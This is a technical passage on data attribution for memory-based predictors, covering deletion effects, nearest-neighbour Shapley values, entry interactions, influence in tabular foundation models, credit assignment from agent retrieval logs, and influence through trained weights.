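Removing e1 from the five-entry memory lowers the probability of A from 0.725 to 0.542, a deletion effect of 0.183. This is smaller than e1's share of 0.40 because the model now divides the remaining raw weights by 1.20 instead of 2.00, which increases the remaining entries' shares and offsets part of the loss.

In a normalised vote, the effect follows from the read weights, with no need to run the model again. Let $a$ be the entry's read weight, let $y$ be 1 if the entry has the predicted label and 0 otherwise, and let $P$ be the prediction. Deleting the entry takes $ay$ out of the sum and $a$ out of the total, which was one:

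$$P_{-e} = \frac{P-ay}{1-a}, \qquad P-P_{-e} = \frac{a\,(y-P)}{1-a}.$$

| Entry | Label | Share of the vote | P(A) without it | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | A | 0.400 | 0.542 | 0.183 |
| e2 | A | 0.300 | 0.607 | 0.118 |
| e3 | B | 0.200 | 0.906 | −0.181 |
| e4 | B | 0.075 | 0.784 | −0.059 |
| e5 | A | 0.025 | 0.718 | 0.007 |

Entry e3 has half of e1's share but almost the same effect in the opposite direction, because the effect also depends on $y-P$, the difference between the entry's label and the model's prediction. The prediction is already 72.5% A, so deleting a vote for A changes it less than deleting a vote for B with the same share. If all the entries have the same label, deleting any one of them has no effect. For example, a model that uses the records of 96 past patients with the same diagnosis would make the same prediction without any one of them, even though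 the prediction is based entirely on those records.

Multiplying an entry's raw weight by $1+\epsilon$ changes the prediction by $\epsilon\, a(y-P)/(1+\epsilon a)$, which is approximately $\epsilon\, a(y-P)$ for tiny $\epsilon$. For e1, $a(y-P)$ is 0.11. Deletion is the case $\epsilon=-1$, where the denominator raises the size of the change to 0.183. The two measures are nearly equal for entries with a small read weight, but the gap grows with the read weight and is largest for the dominant entries, which are usually the ones a user asks about. The values of $a(y-P)$ sum to zero over the whole memory, so they show whether each entry raises or lowers the prediction but can't be used as shares of the output.

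### Copies and replacements

Suppose someone stores e1 twice. The raw weights now total 2.80 and the probability of A rises to 0.804. Deleting either copy brings it back to 0.725, so each copy has an effect of about 0.079, less than half of what e1 had alone. Deleting both lowers the probability by 0.262. With ten copies, deleting one lowers it by 0.006 and deleting all ten lowers it by 0.40. A small deletion effect can therefore mean that an entry hardly matters, or that other entries in memory have the same effect on the output. A hospital that keeps several scans of the same patient would have a milder form of this problem.

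When a model reads a fixed number of neighbours, deleting one of them also brings in the next nearest entry. Suppose an unweighted vote of the nearest three entries gives A a probability of 2/3. Deleting only e3 doesn't change this, because e4 replaces it and has the same label, and neither does deleting only e4, which the model never read. Deleting both brings in e5 and raises the probability of A to 1.

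One formula covers the replacement too. Let $r$ be the result of the read, $v_e$ the deleted entry's value and $v_n$ the value of the next entry in line, and let $b$ be that next entry's raw weight divided by the original total. Then

$$r-r_{-e} = \frac{a\,(v_e-r)-b\,(v_n-r)}{1-a+b}.$$

If no entry replaces the deleted one, $b$ is zero and the effect reduces to the earlier formula. In an unweighted vote, $a$ and $b$ are both $1/K$ and the effect is $(y_e-y_n)/K$, which is zero whenever the two labels match. If the vote of three uses the raw weights, deleting e3 has an effect of −0.125, whereas the formula without replacement would give −0.222. Computing the correct effect requires the replacement entry, which is missing from a record of only the $K$ entries the model read.

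### Averaging over every possible memory

A deletion effect compares the full memory with only one alternative, the memory without that entry. The Shapley value instead averages the effect of adding the entry over all subsets of the other entries. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. In *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) applied it to nearest-neighbour models to divide a buyer's payment among the people who supplied the training data. Their motivating example was a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital in which each patient uploads an encrypted medical record.

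Let $v(S)$ be the score of a model that has only the entries in $S$. With $N$ entries in the full memory $D$, the Shapley value of entry $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

An equivalent procedure is to add the entries to an empty memory one at a time, record how much adding $i$ changes the score, and average that change over all possible orders.

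The argument for this rule is that it is the only one with all four of these properties. The values add up to the score of the full memory minus the score of an empty one. Two entries get equal values if they change the score equally when added to any subset of the others. An entry that never changes the score gets zero. If the score is a sum of two scores, such as those for two queries, each entry's value is the sum of its values for the two. Deletion effects lack the first property. In the table above, they add up to 0.068, while the prediction is 0.725.

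Jia and colleagues used as the score the probability that an unweighted vote gives to the query's correct label $y^*$:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{\min(K,|S|)} \mathbb{1}[y_{(k)}=y^*],$$

where $y_{(k)}$ is the label of the $k$-th nearest entry in $S$. To explain an output instead of pricing data, a user can replace the correct label with the predicted one. In the example both are A.

Direct calculation would need all $2^N$ subsets. Jia and colleagues found a shortcut that gives exact values. Number the entries by distance, with 1 the nearest, and work inward from the farthest. For a memory with at least K entries,

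$$\phi_N = \frac{\mathbb{1}[y_N=y^*]}{N}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{\mathbb{1}[y_i=y^*]-\mathbb{1}[y_{i+1}=y^*]}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}.$$

The shortcut works because entries $i$ and $i+1$ are adjacent in the ordering, so in any subset the same entries are nearer than both. Swapping one for the other matters only if their labels differ and fewer than $K$ nearer entries are present. When entries are added in random order, the second condition holds with probability $\min(K,i)/i$.

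With K = 3 and true label A, the farthest entry, e5, gets 1/5, or 0.20. Entry e4 has a different label from e5, so its value is $0.20-\frac13\cdot\frac34=-0.05$. Entry e3 has the same label as e4 and therefore the same value. The label changes again at e2, so its value is $-0.05+\frac13=0.283$, and e1 gets the same. The five values add up to 2/3, the vote's probability for A.

Oddly, e5 scores 0.20 even though the model read only e1, e2 and e3, and deleting e5 from the full memory changes nothing. That value comes from smaller memories, of one to three entries, that never existed. In a random order, e5 is among the first three arrivals three times out of five, and each time it fills an empty place and adds 1/3 to the score. This may be a fair way to split a payment, because e5's owner did supply a usable example, but it's misleading as an account of one prediction.

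A larger memory shrinks such values but doesn't remove the problem. If all 1,000 entries in a memory had label A, each would have a value of 0.001, including the 997 that weren't used in a vote of three. *Online Class-Incremental Continual Learning with Adversarial Shapley Value* (2020) proves that an entry's value for a single query is positive exactly when its label matches the query's, so the sign adds nothing to a comparison of labels. The scores become more informative when averaged over many queries, because a mislabelled example tends to get negative values from the queries around it.

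The method's main advantage is speed. Each query mostly requires sorting the entries by distance, which takes time proportional to $N\log N$. Jia and colleagues tested it on up to ten million examples and found the exact calculation up to a thousand times faster than estimating the values from random orders. They also proved that calculating values only for the nearest $\max(K, 1/\varepsilon)$ entries and assigning zero to the rest keeps every error below $\varepsilon$.

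However, their score function wrongly divides by K even when the subset holds fewer than K entries. A memory containing only e1 would score 1/3, although a vote with one voter gives A a probability of 1. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) corrects this by dividing by the number of entries that vote and scoring an empty memory as a random guess. The corrected recursion is longer but takes the same order of time.

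| Entry | Label | Deletion effect, nearest three | Shapley value, 2019 | Shapley value, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | A | 0.333 | 0.283 | 0.267 |
| e2 | A | 0.333 | 0.283 | 0.267 |
| e3 | B | 0 | −0.050 | −0.275 |
| e4 | B | 0 | −0.050 | −0.275 |
| e5 | A | 0 | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| Total | | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.167 |

The corrected values add up to 1/6 because the empty memory now scores 1/2. (The deletion effects add up to the output here only because e4, the next in line, has label B.) The values of e3 and e4 change most. The old score already counted an unfilled place as wrong, so filling it with a wrong label did no harm in a small memory. Wang and Jia report that the corrected values are better at finding mislabelled examples on most of their datasets. Entry e5 keeps nearly all of its value, so the corrected scores are no better as an account of what the model read.

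Copying an entry changes its Shapley value less predictably than it changes its deletion effect. Under the 2019 score, e1 has a value of 0.283. Adding a second copy would give each copy 0.300, because it pushes e3 out of the nearest three. With ten copies, each would get 0.085.

### Weighted votes and distance limits

Most memory models weight their neighbours, and the fast recursion doesn't cover that case. Jia and colleagues gave only an exact method whose time grows as $N^K$, which is impractical for a large memory even with five neighbours. Weighted votes are harder because the model divides by a total that changes with the subset, so hardly any two subsets give the same change in score when an entry is added. In an unweighted vote, only a few changes are possible, so an algorithm can count how many subsets give each one.

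Wang, Mittal and Jia (2024), in *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, avoided dividing by the total weight by scoring only whether the winning label is correct, which depends on which class has more weight. They also rounded the weights to a fixed set of levels, and reduced the running time to the order of $N^2$. The resulting values measure each entry's effect on the label but ignore the probability, so when adding an entry moves P(A) from 0.55 to 0.95, that change adds nothing to the entry's value.

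*Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) solves the problem while still dividing by the total weight. The Shapley value depends only on sums of scores over many subsets, and subsets with the same total weight have the same divisor. In the paper's small example, a query has a target of 5 and four pairs of neighbours each have a total weight of 3. The pairs give four different predictions, but their squared errors share the denominator 9, so the errors add up to $(0+25+16+1)/9$. The algorithm keeps a few running sums for each group of subsets with the same total weight instead of listing the subsets. After sorting, its running time grows in proportion to $N$, and with K = 5 it valued 100,000 synthetic examples in 8.5 seconds per query. It handles class probabilities as well as quantities.

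Until then, the practical alternative was to sample random orders. Lyu and Peng gave sampling as much computing time as their exact method and compared the two rankings on ten queries. Kendall's τ between the rankings was 0.93 with 150 training examples but only 0.34 with 100,000. There is therefore little reason to trust sampled Shapley values for a large memory unless a second run has given similar results. Wang, Mittal and Jia found that rounding caused no large deviation in the values for classification, while Lyu and Peng found that rounding to eight levels changed the ranking for regression. The difference in task may explain the different results.

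*Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the model so that every entry within a preset distance of the query votes, however many there are. No other entry replaces a deleted one, and entries beyond the limit get a value of exactly zero. If the limit admitted e1, e2 and e3, e5's value would be zero, and deleting e3 would raise P(A) from 2/3 to 1. The calculation needs no sorting and takes time proportional to $N$.

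The paper is mainly about privacy. One person's score depends on everyone else's data, so publishing that score can reveal who else is in the memory. The researchers built an attack that uses ordinary nearest-neighbour Shapley values to infer whether a given record is in the memory. Its best result was 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but most results were between 0.5 and 0.65.

### Entries that matter only together

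Every score so far gives each entry one number, and these numbers cannot describe how entries work as a group. For example, if an output is either right (1) or wrong (0), the model might need both of two entries to get it right, or either might be enough. The agent described earlier is an example of the second case, since its stored rule and worked example were each sufficient for the right answer.

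| | Deletion effect of each | Shapley value of each | Effect of deleting both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, although deleting one entry ruins the output in the first case and has no effect in the second. Deletion effects distinguish the cases, but they add up to 2 in the first and 0 in the second, while the output's value is 1.

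The last column is the Shapley interaction index. For entries $i$ and $j$ it averages

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

over subsets $S$ of the others. As the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains, a positive index means that the entries have more influence together than the sum of their separate influences, and a negative one means that they have less. Ordinary votes contain interactions too. In the five-entry weighted vote, the deletion effects of e1 and e2 add up to 0.301, but deleting both lowers P(A) by 0.642, from 0.725 to 0.083. Each had been covering for the other.

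With many entries, listing the interactions becomes impossible, since even 24 entries have almost 17 million subsets. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, look for a compact description. A datamodel predicts the outcome for any subset of the training data after observing a sample of subsets. The usual linear kind adds one fixed contribution for each item present. Theirs, in its simpler form, adds up a small number of products:

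$$\hat v = \sum_{r=1}^{R} (\alpha_{r1}+\beta_{r1}z_1)(\alpha_{r2}+\beta_{r2}z_2)\cdots(\alpha_{rd}+\beta_{rd}z_d),$$

where $d$ is the number of items, $z_j$ is 1 if item $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, and the rest are fitted numbers. A single product such as $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ expresses that all four items are necessary, which a linear datamodel can't do. The formula has $2dR$ fitted numbers, compared with $2^d$ for a full table of subsets.

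The test task was built to have strong interactions. Each question requires chaining three relations, and several groups of training data teach the same relation, so some groups are interchangeable and others depend on one another. After 1,024 of the 17 million subsets had been observed, the linear datamodel had a normalised error of 0.669 on unseen subsets, compared with 0.257 for the best conventional nonlinear method and 0.071 for the better of the two tensor models. When every group that taught one of the relations was removed, the linear model's error in predicting the damage was about twice the tensor model's (2.74 against 1.40).

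The advantage was smaller on ordinary data. In a fine-tuning task about sports and music, the share of variance explained rose from 0.579 to 0.668. On news classification with 128 observations, only one of the two tensor models had lower errors than the linear model on both measures, and the difference was small. Simpler methods did better across the full range of budgets. Heidari and colleagues point out that ordinary text classification need not have this kind of structure. So it's unclear how often single scores mislead badly in practice, and a user who suspects redundancy can delete a few similar entries together. These experiments retrained a network for every subset, which takes most of the computation. With a memory, each observation would require only one prediction with some entries hidden.

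### Tabular models that take training rows as input

The deletion test takes little compute in TabR. Because the model encodes each row separately, deleting a row outside the 96 it reads has exactly zero effect. To test one of the 96, the model drops that row, adds the 97th, and reruns the remaining layers. The formula with replacement gives the change in the vector read from memory, but the later layers are nonlinear, so they must be rerun to find the change in the output. Gorishniy and colleagues also apply dropout to the read weights, setting some of them to zero at random during training. The later layers are therefore trained with some neighbours missing, and deleting one doesn't give them an unfamiliar kind of input. The test still leaves out what the row contributed to TabR's weights, which is part of the retraining effect.

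TabPFN has no such leftover, so running it once without the row shows exactly how much the output changes. The read weights in TabPFN-3's final vote can't replace that run, because the vote comes after the 24 in-context blocks that *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) describes.

Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) used such runs in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* to compute leave-one-out effects, which measure how deleting a row changes the model's performance, and approximate Shapley values. For the Shapley values, they started with 3,072 training rows, ran the model on about three random subsets per row, and fitted a linear model that predicts the error from which rows were present. They then kept the 512 rows with the best coefficients. On three datasets, these contexts beat random ones of the same size by 0.57, 1.52 and 3.3 percentage points of ROC AUC, a measure of how well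 a classifier ranks cases. Their subsets had at least 256 rows, so that the model would have enough data. This minimum departs from the definition of the Shapley value, but it also excludes the tiny memories that gave e5 its score.

*Prior-Fitted Networks Scale to Larger Datasets When Treated as Weak Learners* (2025) reran TabPFN to test how strongly it responds to individual training rows. For one query in a six-class task, the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.192, barely above chance. Adding an exact copy of the query, correctly labelled, to the training rows raised this only slightly. Replacing 100 of the training rows with copies raised it to 0.992. In a sharply weighted nearest-neighbour vote, one copy at distance zero could have determined the prediction. This was a single query, but it is a reason not to assume that the most similar row has the largest effect.

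Exact reruns are slow. The time for one pass grows with the square of the number of training rows, so testing each of $n$ rows takes time of order $n^3$. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that recent versions of TabPFN store the processed training rows and reuse them for new queries, but each deletion makes the stored results out of date because the processing of each row depends on the others. *When, Where, How* (2026), a study of which row to label next, measured the effect of adding candidate rows to the context. With TabPFN, it prepared the data again for every candidate and took 253 seconds per run on small datasets and 437 on large ones. With TabICL, a similar model, it shared the preparation among candidates and took 48 and 145 seconds.

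Simplifying the last step is one way to reduce the computation. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the final layer of tabular foundation models with a weighted average of training labels, and reports performance on par with the originals on 55 datasets. It measures how easy a prediction is to inspect by the perplexity of the weights, which is roughly the number of rows that matter (about 3.8 for the five-entry vote). With this final layer, the formula $a(y-P)/(1-a)$ gives the effect of deleting a row from the final vote, but it leaves out the row's influence through the earlier layers.

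*TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) measured that earlier influence by deleting one row at a time from TabICL's context and comparing the vectors of the remaining rows before and after. The typical shift was 2.9% of a vector's length with 512 rows, 0.48% with 4,096 and 0.24% with 8,192. It was 1.6 to 1.8 times larger if the deleted row had a wrong label. The paper treats this as a reason to ignore the shift in large contexts. That argument is incomplete, because a single row's direct effect also shrinks as the context grows, and small shifts in thousands of vectors could still matter relative to that effect.

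Their method, TICDA, runs the model once, takes the vector $m_i$ of every training row, and fits a ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients) from these vectors to the labels. The influence of row $i$ on query $q$ is then

$$s_{iq} = (m_q^\top H^{-1} m_i)\,(r_q^\top r_i),$$

where $H$ is a matrix computed from all the row vectors and $r$ is the regression's error on a row or query. The first factor measures how closely the row and the query are related, and the second whether the regression errs in the same direction on both. A positive score means that giving the row more weight would reduce the error on the query.

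Benihaddadene and colleagues compared TICDA's scores with exhaustive deletion on 38 datasets with up to 4,096 rows. The rank correlation averaged 0.79 for a model called TabDPT and 0.67 for TabICL, and the scores took under three seconds to compute, at least a hundred times faster than deletion. They also corrupted some labels and tested whether the scores could find the affected rows. On TabICL, TICDA scored 0.89 on this test and exact deletion scored 0.80. TICDA did better even though it only approximates exact deletion, so finding bad labels is evidently a different task from measuring what the model depends on.

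In a test on newer models, the researchers ranked rows using TabICL, then removed the lowest-ranked 20% from the context of TabPFN-3, which had played no part in the ranking. TabPFN-3's balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over classes) rose from 59.0% to 65.0%, while removing 20% at random lowered it to 58.3%. This makes the ranking useful for cleaning data, but the same caution applies. A ranking that carries over from one model to another probably reflects the quality of the rows, so it is weak evidence of what TabPFN-3 used for a particular query.

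The correlations of 0.79 and 0.67 are also for self-influence, a row's effect on the prediction for that same row. The correlation fell to 0.33 when Benihaddadene and colleagues scored TabICL's rows by their average effect on other queries, which is closer to what someone explaining an output wants to know. A user with one suspicious row and one prediction to explain does better to rerun the model without that row, which takes a single pass.

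## Can a record of past retrievals show what each entry is worth?

To delete an entry and rerun a prediction, you need the model, the query and everything else that went into the original run. Operators of language-model agents often lack some of these. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many sessions, and its memory holds notes on earlier conversations or on how earlier tasks went. Each note is a stored entry, which papers on agents usually call "a memory". Someone has to decide which notes to keep, and often the only evidence is a log of which entries the agent retrieved for each task, or "episode", and whether it succeeded. Repeating thousands of episodes without one entry would be expensive, and the website or customer involved may have changed since.

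Many systems therefore learn a value for each entry from the log. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, describe the usual rule. After an episode with outcome $r$, the system moves the value $Q_i$ of every retrieved entry a small step towards $r$:

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,(r-Q_i).$$

All the retrieved entries get the same $r$, so an irrelevant note earns as much credit as the useful one next to it. If $Q_i$ is the plain average of $n_i$ outcomes, its expected squared error as an estimate of what the entry contributed is

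$$(v_i^0+a_i)^2+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i},$$

where $v_i^0$ is the average outcome without the entry, $a_i$ is the bias that arises because the agent doesn't retrieve entries at random, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the outcomes. More episodes shrink only the last term.

Yang and colleagues tested this with an agent whose initial memory was 10% noise. Over ten rounds of operating-system tasks, each noisy entry received an average of 3.7 updates that raised its value. When the agent tried rarely used entries more often, that average rose to 7.2 and the success rate fell from 79.2% to 78.4%. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026), which also scores entries by their average outcome, acknowledges that an outcome shared by several entries can't show what each contributed.

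The average outcome of the decisions that used an entry can be a very poor measure of what the entry contributed. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) studied agents that manage investment portfolios, where an entry retrieved just before a rally gets credit for the rally. Across its benchmarks, this average had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the market's performance, but only −0.03 to 0.11 with the entry's measured contribution. Finance is an extreme case, because the market affects every decision made on the same day.

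### Why a fixed number of entries hides every value

A better method might estimate the baseline and all the values together, for example by regression. Behnam's *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* proves that no such method can succeed if the agent always retrieves the same number of entries.

The proof is short if each entry adds a fixed amount to the expected outcome, whatever else the agent retrieves. An entry's Shapley value is then simply that amount. Let $b$ be the baseline (the expected outcome with nothing retrieved), $v_i$ the value of entry $i$, and $S_t$ the set of entries that the agent retrieves in episode $t$. The expected outcome is

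$$b+\sum_{i\in S_t} v_i .$$

Suppose that every $S_t$ has exactly $k$ entries. Take any number $s$, add it to every entry's value, and subtract $ks$ from the baseline:

$$(b-ks)+\sum_{i\in S_t}(v_i+s) \;=\; b-ks+\sum_{i\in S_t}v_i+ks \;=\; b+\sum_{i\in S_t}v_i .$$

Every predicted outcome stays the same, so we can't use the log to choose between the old values and the new ones. More episodes don't help, because each one also has $k$ entries. Standard regression software may still print a value for every entry, but it uses its conventions to pick one of infinitely many equally good fits. Behnam proves that the result also holds when entries interact.

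Suppose a memory has four entries, and the agent has retrieved each of the six possible pairs often enough to establish its success rate. These six rates do not determine the four entries' values, because all three rows below fit the rates exactly.

| Baseline | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entries 1 and 2 | Entries 3 and 4 | Entry 1 alone | Entries 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
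| 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The rows also agree on the other four pairs. Entry 4 is helpful in the first row, useless in the second and harmful in the third, and no further retrieval of pairs can show which is right. The last two columns differ from row to row, so retrieving entry 1 alone and the other three together determines all four values. (Either addition would be enough here, given enough repeats to average out chance.)

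The log of pairs still ranks the entries, since entry 1 is worth 0.1 more than entry 2 in every row, but it can't show where zero lies. An agent that will go on retrieving two entries at a time may need nothing else. When an entry is deleted, the next in line replaces it, so the effect of the deletion is the difference between their two values, in which $s$ cancels. The agent does need to know where zero lies to decide whether to retrieve fewer entries, or to tell a user whether a note does any good at all. The ranking also assumes that values add up. If pairs of entries can interact, a fixed retrieval size generally leaves the differences between Shapley values undetermined too.

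### Shared histories and private entries

Even when the number of entries varies, the log can't separate the values of entries that are always retrieved together. If the agent always retrieves entries 3 and 4 together, raising one value by $s$ and lowering the other by $s$ changes no prediction, so the log can determine at most their sum. This happens whenever two entries rank high for exactly the same queries. Behnam proposes treating such entries as a single unit with one value. This keeps every value the log had determined, but a user who learns that two notes are jointly worth 0.1 still doesn't know which one to delete. The grouping also depends only on retrieval history, so two unrelated notes can end up in one unit while near-duplicates from different episodes stay in separate units.

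Entries can also be available to only one query. HotpotQA, a standard question-answering benchmark, supplies about ten paragraphs with each question. If these are the only entries available for that question and the agent answers it once, the log has one outcome for ten unknown values, which is enough to determine at most one of them. In general, if a query has its own entries, the number of values we can determine from the log is at most the number of episodes for that query.

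### Evidence from benchmarks

Whether a log determines an entry's value depends only on which entries the agent retrieved, not on the outcomes. Behnam could therefore check 14 benchmarks using only the number of episodes and how often the agent retrieved each entry and each pair of entries. The logs did not determine any entry's value in any of the 55 configurations. Twelve of the benchmarks give each question, document or conversation its own entries. The other two share one memory among all questions, but retrieving a fixed number of entries each time was enough to make every value impossible to determine there too.

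This result follows directly from the theorem once the retrieval size is fixed. The audit used fixed sizes of 3, 5 and 10 entries, and added a benchmark's own number where that was different. The audit therefore shows that ordinary test conditions meet the theorem's assumptions, but not that every deployed agent does. For instance, an agent that retrieves everything above a similarity threshold would retrieve a varying number of entries.

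Varying the number of entries retrieved may not be enough either. Behnam varied it among 3, 5 and 8 on a version of HotpotQA with all the paragraphs pooled into one memory, but kept the usual ranking by similarity. The log determined only 0.001 of the values. With this ranking, the agent retrieves a question's top three entries every time the question comes up. If those entries rarely appear for other questions, adding $s$ to each of their values and subtracting $3s$ from the baseline again changes almost nothing.

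Behnam's method, LEDGER, therefore changes what the agent retrieves. It considers the 20 entries most similar to the query, fills about 40% of the retrieval slots with those retrieved least often, and fills the rest by similarity. It then estimates the values that the log determines, with confidence intervals, and reports the others as undetermined. The table compares LEDGER with the usual ranking and with random alternatives on pooled HotpotQA.

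| Retrieval rule | Fraction of values determined | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar entries | 0.001 | – |
| LEDGER | 0.797 | −2.6 |
| Random entries in 10% of episodes | 0.001 | −3.0 |
| Random entries in 30% of episodes | 0.989 | −13.3 |
| Random noise added to the similarities | 0.983 | −14.0 |

LEDGER's loss of accuracy came from questions for which the usual ranking had already found all the evidence. On these questions, the less-used entries sometimes displaced that evidence. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the usual ranking found only 24% of the evidence, and LEDGER raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

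HotpotQA is a favourable case for determining values, though. On two LoCoMo conversations, the fraction determined rose only from 0.193 to 0.321. Behnam also set targets in advance for three of the audited benchmarks (0.50, 0.22 and 0.13), and the results fell short of all three (0.46, 0.13 and 0.08). The HotpotQA comparison also leaves out any accuracy lost by pooling the entries, which was 15.7 points on another benchmark, LongMemEval.

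A determined value can still be wrong. The agent chooses entries to suit the query, so a note that it retrieves mostly for hard questions will look worse than it is. Behnam accepts that values estimated from real logs may be only associations, and tested the confidence intervals only on simulated logs, where the true values are known. In one simulation with 40 entries, LEDGER reported values for 31, and their rank correlation with the true values was 0.892, compared with 0.724 for average outcomes. But when each method was used to select 30% of the entries to keep, 5.5 of 300 test episodes succeeded with LEDGER's selection and 7.1 with the selection based on average outcomes. LEDGER ranks undetermined entries last, so it can discard a valuable entry simply because the log contains too little information about it.

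### Rerunning one decision

The theorem applies to an entry's average value over all queries, when that value is inferred from a log of retrievals and outcomes. Deleting an entry and rerunning one prediction can still show how the entry affects that prediction. This effect can be very different from the average value. For example, a note about a peanut allergy may be worth almost nothing averaged over a year of requests, but it can decide the answer to a question about dinner.

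Some systems do test sets of entries for a single query. *MemLens* (2026) defines a Shapley value for each entry given one query, and uses a language model to judge how useful each set is. Wu and colleagues have the agent write eight drafts of each investment decision using different subsets of the four entries it retrieved: none of them, each of the six pairs, and all four. This adds two more subset sizes to the six pairs in the example above, so the additive values are determined. An entry's contribution is the average result of the four drafts that used it minus the average of the four that didn't. All eight drafts face the same market, so its overall movement cancels out.

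Generating eight drafts takes eight times as much computation as making a single decision, and few other agents could score their drafts so easily. Wu and colleagues can use actual prices to calculate what each draft would have earned, assuming that the agent's trades don't move the market. An agent that books travel or repairs software would have to carry out the task eight times to score its drafts.

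Even then, the measured contributions were noisy. On one benchmark, the entries had a detectable effect in only 2 to 4 of 56 months, about as often as chance would produce. On another, they had a detectable effect on about 85% of days, but their contributions on past days didn't predict their contributions on the following days. So an entry can affect one decision without having a stable value that would help someone decide whether to keep it.

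### Scoring entries from the answer

*MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) avoids the shared outcome by scoring each retrieved entry separately after every answer. Its default score is the fraction of the entry's words that also appear in the answer. The theorem doesn't apply to this score, because the score uses the text of the answer as well as the log. The score is quick to compute but crude. An entry of ten different words can't score above 0.1 when the answer is one word, and an entry that states the same fact as the answer in other words may score zero. The paper's alternative is a form of deletion effect, which takes about ten times as long to compute (67 milliseconds against 6.7).

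Anand and colleagues checked the scores on 1,905 LoCoMo questions for which annotators had marked the entries containing the evidence. For each question, they averaged the scores of the five retrieved entries, then correlated that average with whether the retrieval had found the evidence. The correlation was 0.447 for word overlap and 0.493 for the deletion score, so a high average score is a moderately good sign that the agent retrieved the evidence.

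The correlations don't validate the scores of individual entries. Shuffling each question's five scores among its five entries would change neither the question's average nor the correlations. Both correlations also concern whether the agent found the evidence, not whether it answered correctly, and an agent can find the right note and still answer wrongly. They also don't show that word overlap measures what the model used, since the model may have taken the same words from another entry or already known them.

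In a more practical test, Anand and colleagues also used the word-overlap scores to adjust later retrievals. The system became 1.50 percentage points more likely to find the evidence when it updated scores only after confident answers and gave rarely retrieved entries a bonus. Without these additions, the gain was 0.42 points, which could have been chance. So the scores can be of some help to an agent searching its memory.

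## How does a training example also act through the network's weights?

The scores so far measure what an entry does while it is in memory. In most memory-based predictors, though, each entry is also a training example that helped set the weights of the encoder and the head. If a hospital deletes a patient's record, the model stops reading that record but still compares the remaining ones using an encoder that the deleted record helped train.

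The retraining effect covers both routes. It is the deletion effect plus whatever the example has left behind in the weights:

$$\underbrace{F(M,\theta)-F(M\setminus e,\theta_{-e})}_{\text{retraining effect}} = \underbrace{F(M,\theta)-F(M\setminus e,\theta)}_{\text{deletion effect}} + \underbrace{F(M\setminus e,\theta)-F(M\setminus e,\theta_{-e})}_{\text{trace in the weights}} .$$

The five-entry memory shows how much the trace can matter. Suppose the score is exponential and the encoder has a single trained number, θ, which multiplies every squared distance. The raw weights in the example are those for θ = 1. For any other value, a raw weight of $s$ becomes $s^\theta$. Suppose also that training without e1 would have produced a different θ.

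| θ after training without e1 | P(A) without e1 | Retraining effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.230 |
| 1 | 0.542 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.762 | −0.037 |

The deletion effect is 0.183 in every row. In the top row the retraining effect is larger, and the model would have predicted B. In the bottom row it has the opposite sign, because the encoder would have given about three quarters of the weight to e2, which also has label A. One example among thousands would rarely move a trained number this far, so the problem is usually smaller than in this table. Still, the table shows that the deletion effect does not bound the retraining effect.

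### One derivative with two terms

Finding the trace exactly means retraining the model. To estimate it, consider a small change instead of a full removal. Multiply e's raw weight in memory by $1+\varepsilon$, and multiply its importance in training by the same factor, so that $\varepsilon=-1$ removes it from both. At $\varepsilon=0$ the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{d\varepsilon} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial F}{\partial \varepsilon}}_{\text{memory term}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta F^{\top}\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}}_{\text{weights term}} .$$

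For a weighted vote, the memory term is $a(y-P)$, as in the formula for deletion. In the weights term, the gradient $\nabla_\theta F$ gives how fast the output changes as each network weight increases, and $d\theta/d\varepsilon$ gives how fast each of those weights changes as e counts for more in training.

The weights term is zero if developers trained the encoder and the head on other data and then froze them, as with a hospital's rows in TabPFN-3. It is also zero for text added to a language model's datastore after training, which is how SILO keeps legally risky text out of its weights. Even with a frozen encoder, the term may not be zero if developers then train the head on the stored examples, or if the earlier training data contained a copy of the example.

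Memory Wrap draws 100 training images at random as its memory. For any one prediction, nearly every training image is left out of that memory, so its memory term is zero and it affects the prediction only through the weights.

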